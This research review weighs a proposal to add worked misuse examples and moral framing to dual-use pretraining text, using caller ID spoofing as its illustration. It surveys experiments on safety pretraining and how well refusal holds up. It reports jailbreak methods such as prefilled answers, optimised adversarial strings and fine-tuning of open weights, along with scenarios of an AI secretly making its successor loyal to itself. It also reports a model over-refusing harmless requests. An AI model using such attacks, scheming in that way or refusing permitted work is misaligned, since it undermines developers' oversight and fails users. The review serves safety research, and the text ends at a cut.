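# Adding misuse examples to dual-use technical training text: moral framing against added uplift

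## The proposal and the argument for it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text, its corpus. Some of that text is dual-use, meaning that it helps people do legitimate work but could also help someone do harm. Developers can leave dual-use text out of the corpus, keep it and train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards. Another proposal is to keep the text, add a concrete example of its misuse, and explain why the misuse is wrong, so that the model learns the moral side of a subject together with the facts. However, an example concrete enough to teach this may also contain enough detail to help someone carry out the misuse.

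### How a corpus becomes an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes how developers and data workers prepare a training corpus, the first step in building a model. They gather raw text from across the internet, remove duplicates, try to balance the topics, and filter out some of what they judge harmful. At this stage a developer can also rewrite a document or add to it.

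Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model estimates its probability given the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise that probability. Training therefore reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens xₜ of the corpus. This sum is calculated the same way for facts and moral judgements, so if a document contains a technical explanation, then a description of a crime, then a condemnation of the crime, the model gets better at producing all three.

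*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting base model an extremely powerful "auto-complete" tool. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer, and teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Aydin and his colleagues argue that this comes too late, because the model has already absorbed the great majority of its patterns of reasoning, along with whatever values were in the raw text, and the official values are added only superficially. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes the narrower and less disputable point that refusal training and the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs guard against dangerous answers but leave the stored knowledge unchanged. Someone who gets past these safeguards can therefore still obtain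 that knowledge.

### What makes text dual-use

Programming is the usual example of a dual-use skill. The *International AI Safety Report*'s update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI systems that write code well are valuable for honest work and could also assist cyberattacks. A developer who withholds a harmful ability will therefore often withhold a useful one too.

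Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built a toy world that separates harmless from harmful uses exactly. Their invented medical corpus links drugs to good and bad outcomes. A sentence that goes from a drug to a bad outcome ("drug B leads to heart failure") counts as harmless, because a patient may be asking about side effects. A sentence that states the same fact in reverse, from heart failure to a drug that causes it, counts as harmful, because it answers the question a poisoner would ask.

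The researchers then deleted every sentence of the harmful kind, pretrained a small model on the rest, and post-trained it to refuse harmful requests. The model refused direct requests, but when the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and let it continue, it complied with 30.6% of harmful requests (the attack success rate). The drugs were invented and the model was tiny, so this is weak evidence about real chemistry, but it suggests that neutral dual-use text already contains part of the harmful knowledge and that a model can work out some of the rest. Any estimate of what a misuse example adds therefore has to exclude what the model could already learn or infer from the neutral text.

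### One passage in four versions

Caller ID sends the caller's number, and sometimes a name, to the receiving phone while the network sets up the call. An explanation of how it works would suit an encyclopedia or a course for telephone engineers. The explanation is also mildly dual-use, because the displayed number can be false.

Criminals falsify caller ID, a practice known as spoofing. According to the *Position Paper on Caller ID Spoofing* (2025) from Europol, the European Union's police agency, they pose as banks, government agencies, utility companies or family members, and talk people into making payments or giving up sensitive information. Some have made an emergency call appear to come from a victim's own address, which sends the emergency services there in force. Europol puts the losses from spoofing at about EUR 850 million a year worldwide. People in the United States reported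 losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, though that figure includes scams that didn't involve a telephone.

The people who fight caller ID spoofing need the same knowledge. In July 2021 the Finnish operator Elisa found that on weekdays up to 90% of its incoming calls from abroad were fraudulent. Finnish networks now block foreign calls that display a Finnish number unless they can verify them. Designing that check requires understanding how callers can falsify the displayed number, and the check must still let through Finns calling home from abroad.

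Now take the encyclopedia passage in four versions. The neutral version explains the service and stops.

The warning version adds a sentence or two: criminals sometimes fake the number, this hurts people, and nobody should do it.

The victim version adds an account of one fraud. A retired teacher answers a call that shows her bank's name. The caller tells her that her account is under attack, and she believes him and moves her savings where he directs. For months she is too ashamed to tell her children. The writer gives the sum she lost, explains why the deception was wrong, and describes what a responsible engineer does on learning of the weakness. The reader learns that such frauds exist and how a victim experiences one, but gains no better idea of how to set one up.

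The worked version keeps the moral framing and explains the fraud step by step from the fraudster's side, in enough detail for someone to follow. This report describes that version without reproducing it, because the arguments for and against it don't depend on the particular steps, and it is the only one of the four versions that would be useful to a fraudster.

### What the proposal is, and three things it is not

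The proposal is for developers to take neutral, dual-use technical text, leave it intact, add a worked misuse example and moral framing, and pretrain on the result. A worked misuse example is a passage showing how a person applies a piece of technical knowledge to cause harm, in enough detail to follow. Moral framing is text on why the use is wrong, whom it hurts and how a responsible person acts. The hope is that the model will refuse harmful requests more reliably without giving malicious users much they did not already have.

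The proposal, by definition, adds both a worked example of misuse and moral framing. Moral framing alone would produce a warning or a description of the victims, and neither is very objectionable. Without the framing, the worked example would be instructions for misuse.

Researchers already use three methods that sound much like this proposal. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) briefly defines all three, which it adopted from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025).

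Rewriting starts from a document that already contains harmful material. A second model rewrites the document, keeping the useful facts and explaining why the behaviour is unsafe.

Labelling marks a harmful document but otherwise leaves it unchanged. Sam and colleagues insert a special warning token into harmful text, with a 5% chance at each position, so that the model learns to associate the token with harmful content. When the model later writes an answer, a search procedure can drop any draft in which the token seems likely to come next. Li and colleagues label harmless text as well, adding "safe" or "unsafe" after roughly every hundred words of each document in the corpus.

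Refusal training pairs a harmful request with a reply that declines it, briefly explains why and, where possible, offers something safer. This is normally done in post-training, although Sam's group also includes such dialogues in the pretraining corpus.

In rewriting and refusal training, the harm is already in the web page or the request, and developers tone it down or respond to it. Labelling marks existing content. These methods would leave a neutral page on caller ID unchanged, or at most add a few labels reading "safe". The proposal would add an example of fraud to the same page. Even good results for the other methods therefore do not carry over to the proposal by themselves, because none of those methods adds harmful detail to a corpus that lacked it.

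### Six premises

At its strongest, the case for the proposal runs as follows.

1. Moral framing in pretraining text shapes how the finished model behaves.
2. A model handles a harm better if its training text covered that harm.
3. Concrete examples of misuse teach this better than general accounts do.
4. The moral frame stays attached to the knowledge, so that a person who draws out the one gets the other with it.
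5. The examples add little uplift, meaning extra ability to do harm beyond what a person has without the model.
6. No safer measure does as well.

Therefore developers should attach worked misuse examples, with moral framing, to dual-use text in the corpus.

For its conclusion to follow strictly, the argument also needs the principle that developers should adopt a measure when its benefits outweigh its harms and nothing safer offers the same benefits. Few people would dispute this principle, so the disagreement is about the numbered premises.

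Aydin and colleagues come closest to arguing for premises 1 and 4 in print. They want developers to build values into the corpus from the first token, which they expect to make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate. Their vision paper reports no experiments and does not propose misuse examples. However, in one of their sample texts, the narrator reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data. The narrator concludes that one lie required more lies, and that the affair ruined the scientist's legacy and damaged public trust in research. The text does not describe how the scientist falsified the data. It corresponds to the victim version in the caller ID example.

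That points to an ambiguity in premise 3. An example can be concrete about the harm (who lost what, and how it felt) or about the method, and the victim version is concrete only about the harm. To support the proposal, premise 3 has to mean that detail about the method teaches something that detail about the harm does not. This is much less obvious than the general claim that people learn from examples, and some findings that look favourable don't bear on it. For instance, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding from *Teaching Claude Why* that training examples work better when they explain why a response is appropriate than when they merely show the right action. This is evidence for giving reasons, which all three morally framed versions can do.

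The literature is divided on premise 2. Sam and colleagues cite work that removes harmful text from the corpus to make models safer, and other work suggesting that models trained without such text fail to recognise harmful content and so comply more readily. Even clear evidence that exposure helps would not settle what the text has to contain, since a model could learn about caller ID fraud from accounts of what happens to its victims.

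Premise 4 matters most when the user is hostile, not when a telephone engineer asks an honest question. The moral framing has to hold when someone disguises a request, or downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can obtain and alter) and trains it further to remove the framing but keep the steps for misuse.

Whether premise 5 holds depends on the subject. Bengio and colleagues define the related notion of marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For caller ID spoofing, the marginal risk may be close to zero. Europol reports that criminal networks already run "spoofing-as-a-service" platforms, so a would-be fraudster can rent the tools and has little need of an explanation. Reasoning the same way about pathogens would be reckless. The caller ID example is mild enough to discuss safely,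 but its mildness also makes the proposal look better than a more dangerous example would.

Premise 6 has to hold against several alternatives. Developers could remove the dangerous subject from the corpus, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did with dual-use biology. They could also rely on post-training, or on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The hardest alternative to answer is the victim version, which keeps nearly everything attractive about the proposal but leaves out the part that could help a criminal.

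Premises 1 to 4 are empirical. Training models on different corpora and comparing their behavior could settle each of them, at least for a given model size. The last two are only partly empirical. Experiments can estimate uplift, but whether a given amount is small depends on how bad the resulting harm would be. Judging what "does as well" also requires weighing several things, including the reduction in harmful answers, the loss of usefulness, and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones).

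The conclusion depends on all six premises. If framing in pretraining doesn't affect later behaviour, the examples add risk without benefit. If a model can refuse requests about things it never learned, developers can leave the subject out of the training text instead. If warnings or victims' stories teach the model as much as examples with steps do, the steps are unnecessary. If a hostile user can get the model to drop the moral framing, that user can still get the steps. If the examples add a lot of uplift, the proposal fails whatever its moral effects, and if a safer measure works as well, the proposal is unnecessary.

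The argument is fragile because it needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. They are surely not independent, and some of the dependence works against the proposal. Premise 3 requires enough detail to make a real difference to the model, while premise 5 requires that the same detail make almost no difference to a criminal. Both can be true, but premise 5 becomes harder to defend as the examples become more detailed.

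If one premise fails, the others still have some use. For example, someone could doubt that step-by-step detail adds anything but accept that framing matters, that exposure helps and that the frame holds. They would still have a decent case for the victim version.

### Whether anyone has tested it

Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no experiment that added worked misuse examples to neutral technical text and then measured both the model's behaviour and the uplift. A company may have tried it privately. The public literature does include some related experiments, most of them from 2026.

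The closest work is by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They used a classifier to score every document in a 500-billion-token corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They then annotated every document that scored 3 or more, plus a random sample of benign documents with the same total number of tokens. This came to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Each annotation is a short first-person reflection, 53 tokens long on average, written by another model guided by a written constitution of values. They inserted each one at a random point in the document, where it comments on the preceding text. Models trained on these reflections followed the constitution better and resisted attacks better than models trained on the same documents without them.

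Because the benign half also received reflections, some neutral technical pages presumably acquired a moral comment, which is the closest any of this work comes to the caller ID case. But Minder and colleagues added no new misuse. They added reflections to harmful text already in the corpus and to benign text that stayed benign, so there was no added uplift to worry about. They tested for constitution following, choices in moral dilemmas, resistance to attacks, general ability and over-refusal. Their experiment therefore bears on premise 1 but not on premises 3 and 5.

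*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes an experiment that leans toward teaching facts instead of moral framing. The researchers used a model to rewrite real scientific papers as a corpus of facts about how people and living systems depend on each other, then continued a model's pretraining on it, hoping to instill concern for the welfare of both. They included cases in which the cheaper option was the right choice, so that the model would not learn that caution is always correct. Anyone adding misuse examples to a corpus would face a similar problem, since a model trained on text that mentions caller ID mainly in connection with fraud might respond warily to telephone engineers.

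*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used invented stories instead of recast papers. In each story, an AI system faces a dilemma and takes either the good course or the bad one. Some of the stories are therefore concrete examples of bad conduct, but the wrongdoer is an AI and the stories are not attached to technical text. Generating about a billion tokens of them cost roughly $500, so the cost of writing examples does not explain why nobody has published a test of the proposal itself.

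## Does moral framing in pretraining change what models do?

The argument's first premise is that moral framing in pretraining text shapes how the finished model behaves. Several teams have trained models with and without some kind of framing, and the models trained with framing mostly behave better, sometimes by a wide margin. These results give the proposal limited support, because much of the improvement comes from bare labels that give no moral reasons, and none of these teams added a misuse example to neutral technical text.

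### Labels without reasons

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early test on small models with 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of the corpus, and the researchers put a "good" label before every sentence that scored well enough and a "bad" label before the rest. Ordinary pretraining raises log p(x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is a whole sentence. Their method, conditional training, raises log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ), where cᵢ is the label before sentence xᵢ. The model still learns from the bad sentences, but it learns to expect them after a bad label. To generate text, the researchers begin each output with a good label.

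Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's output (a classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage is toxic) from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Starting early helped in a test on leaks of personal information such as phone numbers, where lower scores are better. A model with labels throughout training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for models that received feedback only in the second half of training and 0.0023 for those that received it only in the last tenth. The labelled models also resisted automated attacks better, but their scores kept getting worse through ten rounds of attacks.

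The researchers also used conditional training to make models follow Python's style guide. It worked there too, although deleting the worst files worked better. So conditional training is not specific to morality. The model learns to distinguish two kinds of text, and the developer chooses which kind it generates. This is good evidence that annotations in a corpus affect behaviour, but it doesn't show whether moral reasons do.

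### Turning harmful text into moral text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues supplied reasons as well as labels, and they used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters. They first used two automatic scorers to rate each web page for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5, and kept the higher score because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. Such scorers can misrate technical text. One model they tried gave a 4 to a student's post about motorised sunglasses, on the grounds that it suggested self-harm and radiation exposure.

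The researchers left pages that scored 0 unchanged. They used a language model to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures that explained the harm. For instance, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child and talks about racism. The rewritten pages totaled about 100 billion tokens.

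The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into refusal dialogues on subjects such as fraud and hacking. They then had a model turn those dialogues into "moral education" articles, which explain in the style of an educational website why such conduct is wrong. These articles are the ingredient closest to pure moral framing.

Finally, the researchers scattered the special warning token through harmful pages without rewriting them. At each step as the model writes an answer, the SafeBeam search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the token.

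All the models then went through nearly the same post-training, which included training to refuse. Afterwards, even the model trained on raw web text refused almost everything in four standard collections of harmful requests, as did the others. Differences appeared when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems. Such harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, and how much it weakened them depended heavily on the pretraining corpus.

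| Pretraining corpus | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues report the first and last figures in this series, 38.8% and 8.4%, in the final version of their paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The intermediate figures come from their preprint, which first appeared in April 2025.

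The researchers found a similar result before post-training, when they gave each model the beginning of a harmful passage and let it continue. The model trained on raw text completed 44% of the passages harmfully, compared with 11% for the model with the full treatment. General ability barely changed, with an average over nine benchmarks of 42.8% for raw text and 42.9% for everything except the tokens. On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, the treated models were, if anything, more helpful than the ordinary one.

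These large effects are strong evidence that pretraining text influences what a model will later agree to do. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is odd, since the model that saw only the safest pages did worse than the one that saw everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never seen harmful patterns and so didn't learn how to respond to them. That explanation concerns exposure, the subject of premise 2, but it also makes the later rows harder to interpret, because the rewritten pages brought back harmful subjects together with moral explanations.

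### What the experiment leaves open

The main difficulty is that Maini and colleagues made harmful text safer, while the proposal does the reverse. On their scale, an encyclopedia page about caller ID would presumably score 0. With a worked example of fraud added, it might well score 4 or 5, and their method would then turn it into a refusal and a moral article. Anyone convinced by the study would have a reason to remove worked examples from the corpus. The warning tokens are a partial exception because they leave harmful pages otherwise intact, but those pages were already on the web.

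It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from moral explanation. The researchers write that moral education "brings the largest gain", but in their figures it brings the smallest. Compared with the model that saw only the safest pages, adding the rewritten pages lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 percentage points. Adding refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5 points, moral education by another 5.1, and the warning tokens with SafeBeam by about another 11.6. The reduction from moral education was also the smallest proportionally, at about a fifth of the remaining rate, while the tokens and SafeBeam removed more than half.

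This may understate the effect of moral education, because the steps are cumulative. The articles came after the refusal dialogues and reworked the same material, so they had less left to add. Their effect alone might have been much larger than 5.1 points, or smaller. The study also lacks a control model trained on the same harmful pages after a neutral rewrite, one that tones down the dangerous detail without explaining why it is wrong. Some of the rewritten pages' effect could therefore come from the toning down.

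The tests measure compliance, and a model that refuses a request may still contain the knowledge needed to fulfil it. These models contained little knowledge. The best scored 28.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing would earn 25%. Their results therefore can't show how much a more capable model would help someone who got past its refusals.

Li and colleagues looked at this more directly in their toy world of invented drugs. They compared deleting the harmful sentences with rewriting each one to keep the fact but describe the outcome as dangerous. When the opening of an answer was already written, the model trained on rewritten sentences gave the harmful answer 43.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% after deletion. After harmless further training, the rates were 62.0% and 43.2%. The rewriting was crude and the model had only 135 million parameters.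 Still, explicitly stating the danger left the fact available to someone who would misuse it, and this experiment resembles the proposal more closely than anything in *Safety Pretraining* does.

Li's group also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini's team released, and found it less robust than one would expect from the table. When the opening of a harmful answer was already written, SafeLM complied with 60.9% of requests, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary model with standard safety training. Against an attack that adds an optimised string of odd words to the request, SafeLM did better than the ordinary model on one collection of requests and slightly worse on another.

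SafeLM also turned down harmless work. It refused to write an advertisement for diapers on the grounds that it would not help with children's products, and to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate. On a test of following precise instructions it scored 13.1%, about half the ordinary model's 27.4%, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap to over-refusal. The comparison is rough, because SafeLM was trained on six times as much text and had different post-training. SafeLM ran without SafeBeam in these attacks, but anyone who downloads a model can leave SafeBeam out, so the attack results fairly show what the training alone achieves against a determined user.

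### When the framing begins

A developer who adds moral framing has to decide when in pretraining to introduce it. The framing may stay superficial if it is introduced late, but it may interfere with learning language if it is introduced early. Sam and colleagues tested this with the same ingredients and model size as *Safety Pretraining*. They trained three models on 600 billion tokens each, introducing the framed material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Each model trained only on safe text until that point, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

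The best time to start the framing depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the safest models straight after pretraining were those whose framing began 20% or 60% of the way through, and the model with safe text throughout was the least safe. Starting in the middle of training also worked best after post-training, and starting at 20% worked best after the researchers trained the models on mathematics problems. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best at all three stages, presumably because the model had the most time to learn what the warning token means.

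Against attacks with optimised strings of words, however, models that used SafeBeam held up much better if their framing had begun at 20% or 60%. The timing made no noticeable difference for models without SafeBeam.

For premise 1, the most useful comparison is between the three models trained on framed text and the one that was not. Immediately after pretraining, all three were safer than the model without framing. But that model had also been trained on less text about harmful subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of moral explanation from that of exposure to the subject. The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the design, which is that models that started on framed text earlier also got more of it in total. They reply that more framed text was not consistently better, which is true but only a partial answer. With ordinary sampling, the model trained on the most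 framed text was not the safest.

The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using only a model's internal activations. It did best on the models trained on the framing earliest, especially those with warning tokens. Yet these models did not behave best under ordinary sampling. A model can apparently distinguish harmful text quite well and still produce it, so better recognition of misuse does not by itself show that the moral framing worked.

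Framing did no obvious damage to general ability. The average over seven benchmarks was 37.2% when framing started at 0%, 36.7% when it started at 20%, 35.6% when it started at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text throughout. Most of the gap between the first and last figures comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which those models scored 12.7% and 6.0% respectively. In *Safety Pretraining*, the framed models did slightly worse on TriviaQA than the model trained on only the safest pages, so its figures don't support the explanation that rewritten pages pass on facts missing from the safe text.

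Over-refusal also changed little. On harmless requests, an earlier start made models slightly more willing to help under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, it made them refuse somewhat more often, but the answers they did give were more helpful. This is more encouraging than the diaper advertisement finding, and the two are hard to reconcile unless differences in post-training and testing explain the gap.

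### Stories about well-behaved AI

The largest measured effects come from training on text about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and then asked them 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant a good option and a bad one. In one question, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the assistant's own values.

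For each of 2,671 of these questions, the researchers generated thousands of their stories of good and bad conduct, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each story explains why the AI avoided the alternative. The stories made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers wrote none for the remaining questions, so that they could test whether any effect spread to those questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the model picked the bad option.

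| Pretraining corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. It also lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only at the end of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Finished models chose the bad option 13.2% of the time with stories throughout training and 15.2% with half a billion tokens of them at the very end. Scores for general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on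 average.

Like the proposal, the good stories often pair a bad option with a reason against it, because they show an AI considering the option before rejecting it. The discussion of premise 3 covers whether any effect on the model comes from the reason or from the example.

The stories of bad conduct made the model slightly worse before post-training, but afterwards it chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has met many times. This would support putting misuse examples into a corpus. However, when they added the bad stories late in training, some of the models stayed worse even after post-training, so the result depends on details that nobody yet understands.

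These numbers support only cautious conclusions, because picking one of two listed options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the researchers could do only one training run for each corpus. The good stories also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

More importantly for the proposal, the questions cover what an AI does on its own account, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power, rather than whether it would help a criminal. Improving one may not improve the other. Post-training made the model trained on good stories choose badly slightly more often. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between their post-training data, which dealt mainly with misuse and offensive content, and the stories, which dealt with AI systems that escape control. If training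 against misuse does little for an AI's own conduct, stories about that conduct may also do little to prevent misuse.

### What later training does to the effect

Developers put models through post-training before releasing them for general use, so the effect of the framing has to survive that stage. In the cleanest test of this, Li and colleagues inserted their "safe" and "unsafe" labels in pretraining only, in post-training only, in both or in neither, and then attacked each model by writing the opening of a harmful answer. The model without labels complied with 64.2% of the requests. Labels in pretraining alone left the rate about the same (65.5%), while labels in post-training alone lowered it to 17.7% and labels in both lowered it to 7.5%.

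Before any post-training, the model pretrained with labels completed 2.9% of harmful passages, compared with 9.9% for the ordinary model. After post-training without labels, this benefit disappeared under attack. When post-training also used labels, the labels from pretraining more than halved the remaining failures. In this case, pretraining strengthened a behaviour that post-training had to maintain.

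Moral prose may last through post-training better than labels, because a label is an unusual format that a model can simply stop producing. The stories in *Alignment Pretraining* kept most of their effect through post-training that didn't mention them, though this may be because nothing in that training contradicted them.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* makes that second explanation a serious worry. Its experiments used models of up to 110 billion parameters, much larger than any of the others here, though the researchers continued training existing models rather than starting from scratch. In an invented world, the model sends out trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. The researchers trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then gave it 8,192 practical examples in which the charter and profit lead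 to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers repeated this after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher plainly chooses profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time, so those few examples had more effect than the large set of documents.

The documents did affect behavior when the examples were consistent. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised the rate at which the largest model followed the two missing rules from 19% to 53%. A smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, improved only from 26% to 37%. But the charter was a fictional set of rules for merchant ships, not a moral code, and an attitude to fraud that runs through a whole corpus might be harder to dislodge.

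The models' statements about the charter hardly changed. The model that had switched to profit could still recite the rules, and it stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. In a further test, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose profit. Asking a model for its opinion of caller ID fraud would therefore be a poor test of whether moral framing had worked. The researchers would have to ask it to help with such fraud, and ask again after further training.

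## Does a model need to know a harm in order to refuse it?

According to premise 2, a model handles a harm better if its training text covered that harm. The odd 43.8% result in *Safety Pretraining*, where the model trained only on the safest pages did worst, is weak evidence for this, but other results conflict. Models trained on abusive forum posts become easier to steer away from abuse, yet a model trained on almost no medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than one with medical knowledge.

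Much of the conflict comes from treating refusal of a whole subject as the same task as refusing only the harmful questions within it. A model can refuse a whole subject while knowing very little about it. To refuse only the harmful questions and still answer the rest, it probably needs some knowledge of the harm, but no experiment so far shows that it needs to know the steps for causing it.

### What abusive text teaches a model

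Researchers first studied this question with insults and threats, which developers often filter out of a corpus. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how such filtering affects models. They used an automatic classifier to score each document of a web corpus for toxicity from 0 to 1, removed everything above a chosen score, and pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on what remained. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead. They then trained each model a little further on labelled examples and tested how well it identified toxic text.

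| Web text kept | Identifying toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | baseline | baseline |
| All but the least toxic 8% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| The least toxic 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| The least toxic 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved the toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard to detect. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's fourth and last round, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, an easier collection. Exposure to toxic text apparently helps most with recognising the difficult cases.

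The strict filter also left the model with much less text to learn from, which could explain some of the loss but probably not most of it. Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter on the same corpus, and it raised toxicity identification by 1.8% even though it removed more than half of the text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed a reason why exposure helps. A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for a harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity disturbs the harmless concept too.

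The researchers measure this crowding as the entanglement of a feature i:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the feature is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

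The researchers tested this on a tiny model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. The features were artificial sequences, and the researchers varied how often some of them appeared in the training data. Rare features were badly entangled. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on a corpus carefully cleaned of toxic text would have a concept of toxicity that is badly entangled with other concepts.

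To test the analogy on real text, Li and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on clean web text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the corpus, in steps of 5 percentage points, but kept the amount of clean text fixed so that a lack of it could not explain any differences. They then trained linear classifiers to separate toxic from harmless statements using the activations of each attention head, a small component of the model. With 25% 4chan text, average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but more heads reached high accuracy. The second change matters because their main method for reducing toxicity acts on only 30 heads.

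That method, steering, shifts the activations of the chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores are for continuations of Toxigen prompts and run from 0 to 100. The loss is the average −log p per token on ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Intervention | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean corpus | Loss, 10% 4chan |
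|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model exposed to 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With even weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and its loss barely rose. Direct preference optimisation, an ordinary post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, also left the exposed model less toxic, with a toxicity score of 27.5 against 38.9 for the clean model. The difference was much smaller after plain training on good answers, with 37.6 for the exposed model and 39.3 for the clean one. The benefit under steering peaked when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data and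 shrank beyond that.

This is good evidence that exposure can sharpen a model's concept of a harm. It is weaker evidence about how much using that concept damages the model's language, because strong steering damaged the exposed model's language more than the clean model's. On a second set of prompts, exposure brought no advantage when the damage was roughly equal. Medium steering lowered the exposed model's toxicity to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering lowered the clean model's to 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

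The evidence about refusal is weaker still. The researchers attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by an optimised string of characters. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the exposed one. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The gap with strong steering is only 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

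The 4chan posts also came without any moral framing, so anything the model gained from them came from exposure alone. And unlike most misuse, abuse requires no technical knowledge, so adding insults to a corpus gives nobody a dangerous new ability.

*Alignment Pretraining* similarly suggests that its model trained without most discussion of AI was probably ignorant of the considerations that bear on deceptive actions. The paper proposes that developers might combine approaches by adding good examples, putting existing discussion of misaligned AI in a better context and filtering out selected harmful material. But before post-training, the filtered model chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary web text, so any ignorance did no visible harm at that stage.

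### Learning an answer in order to refuse it

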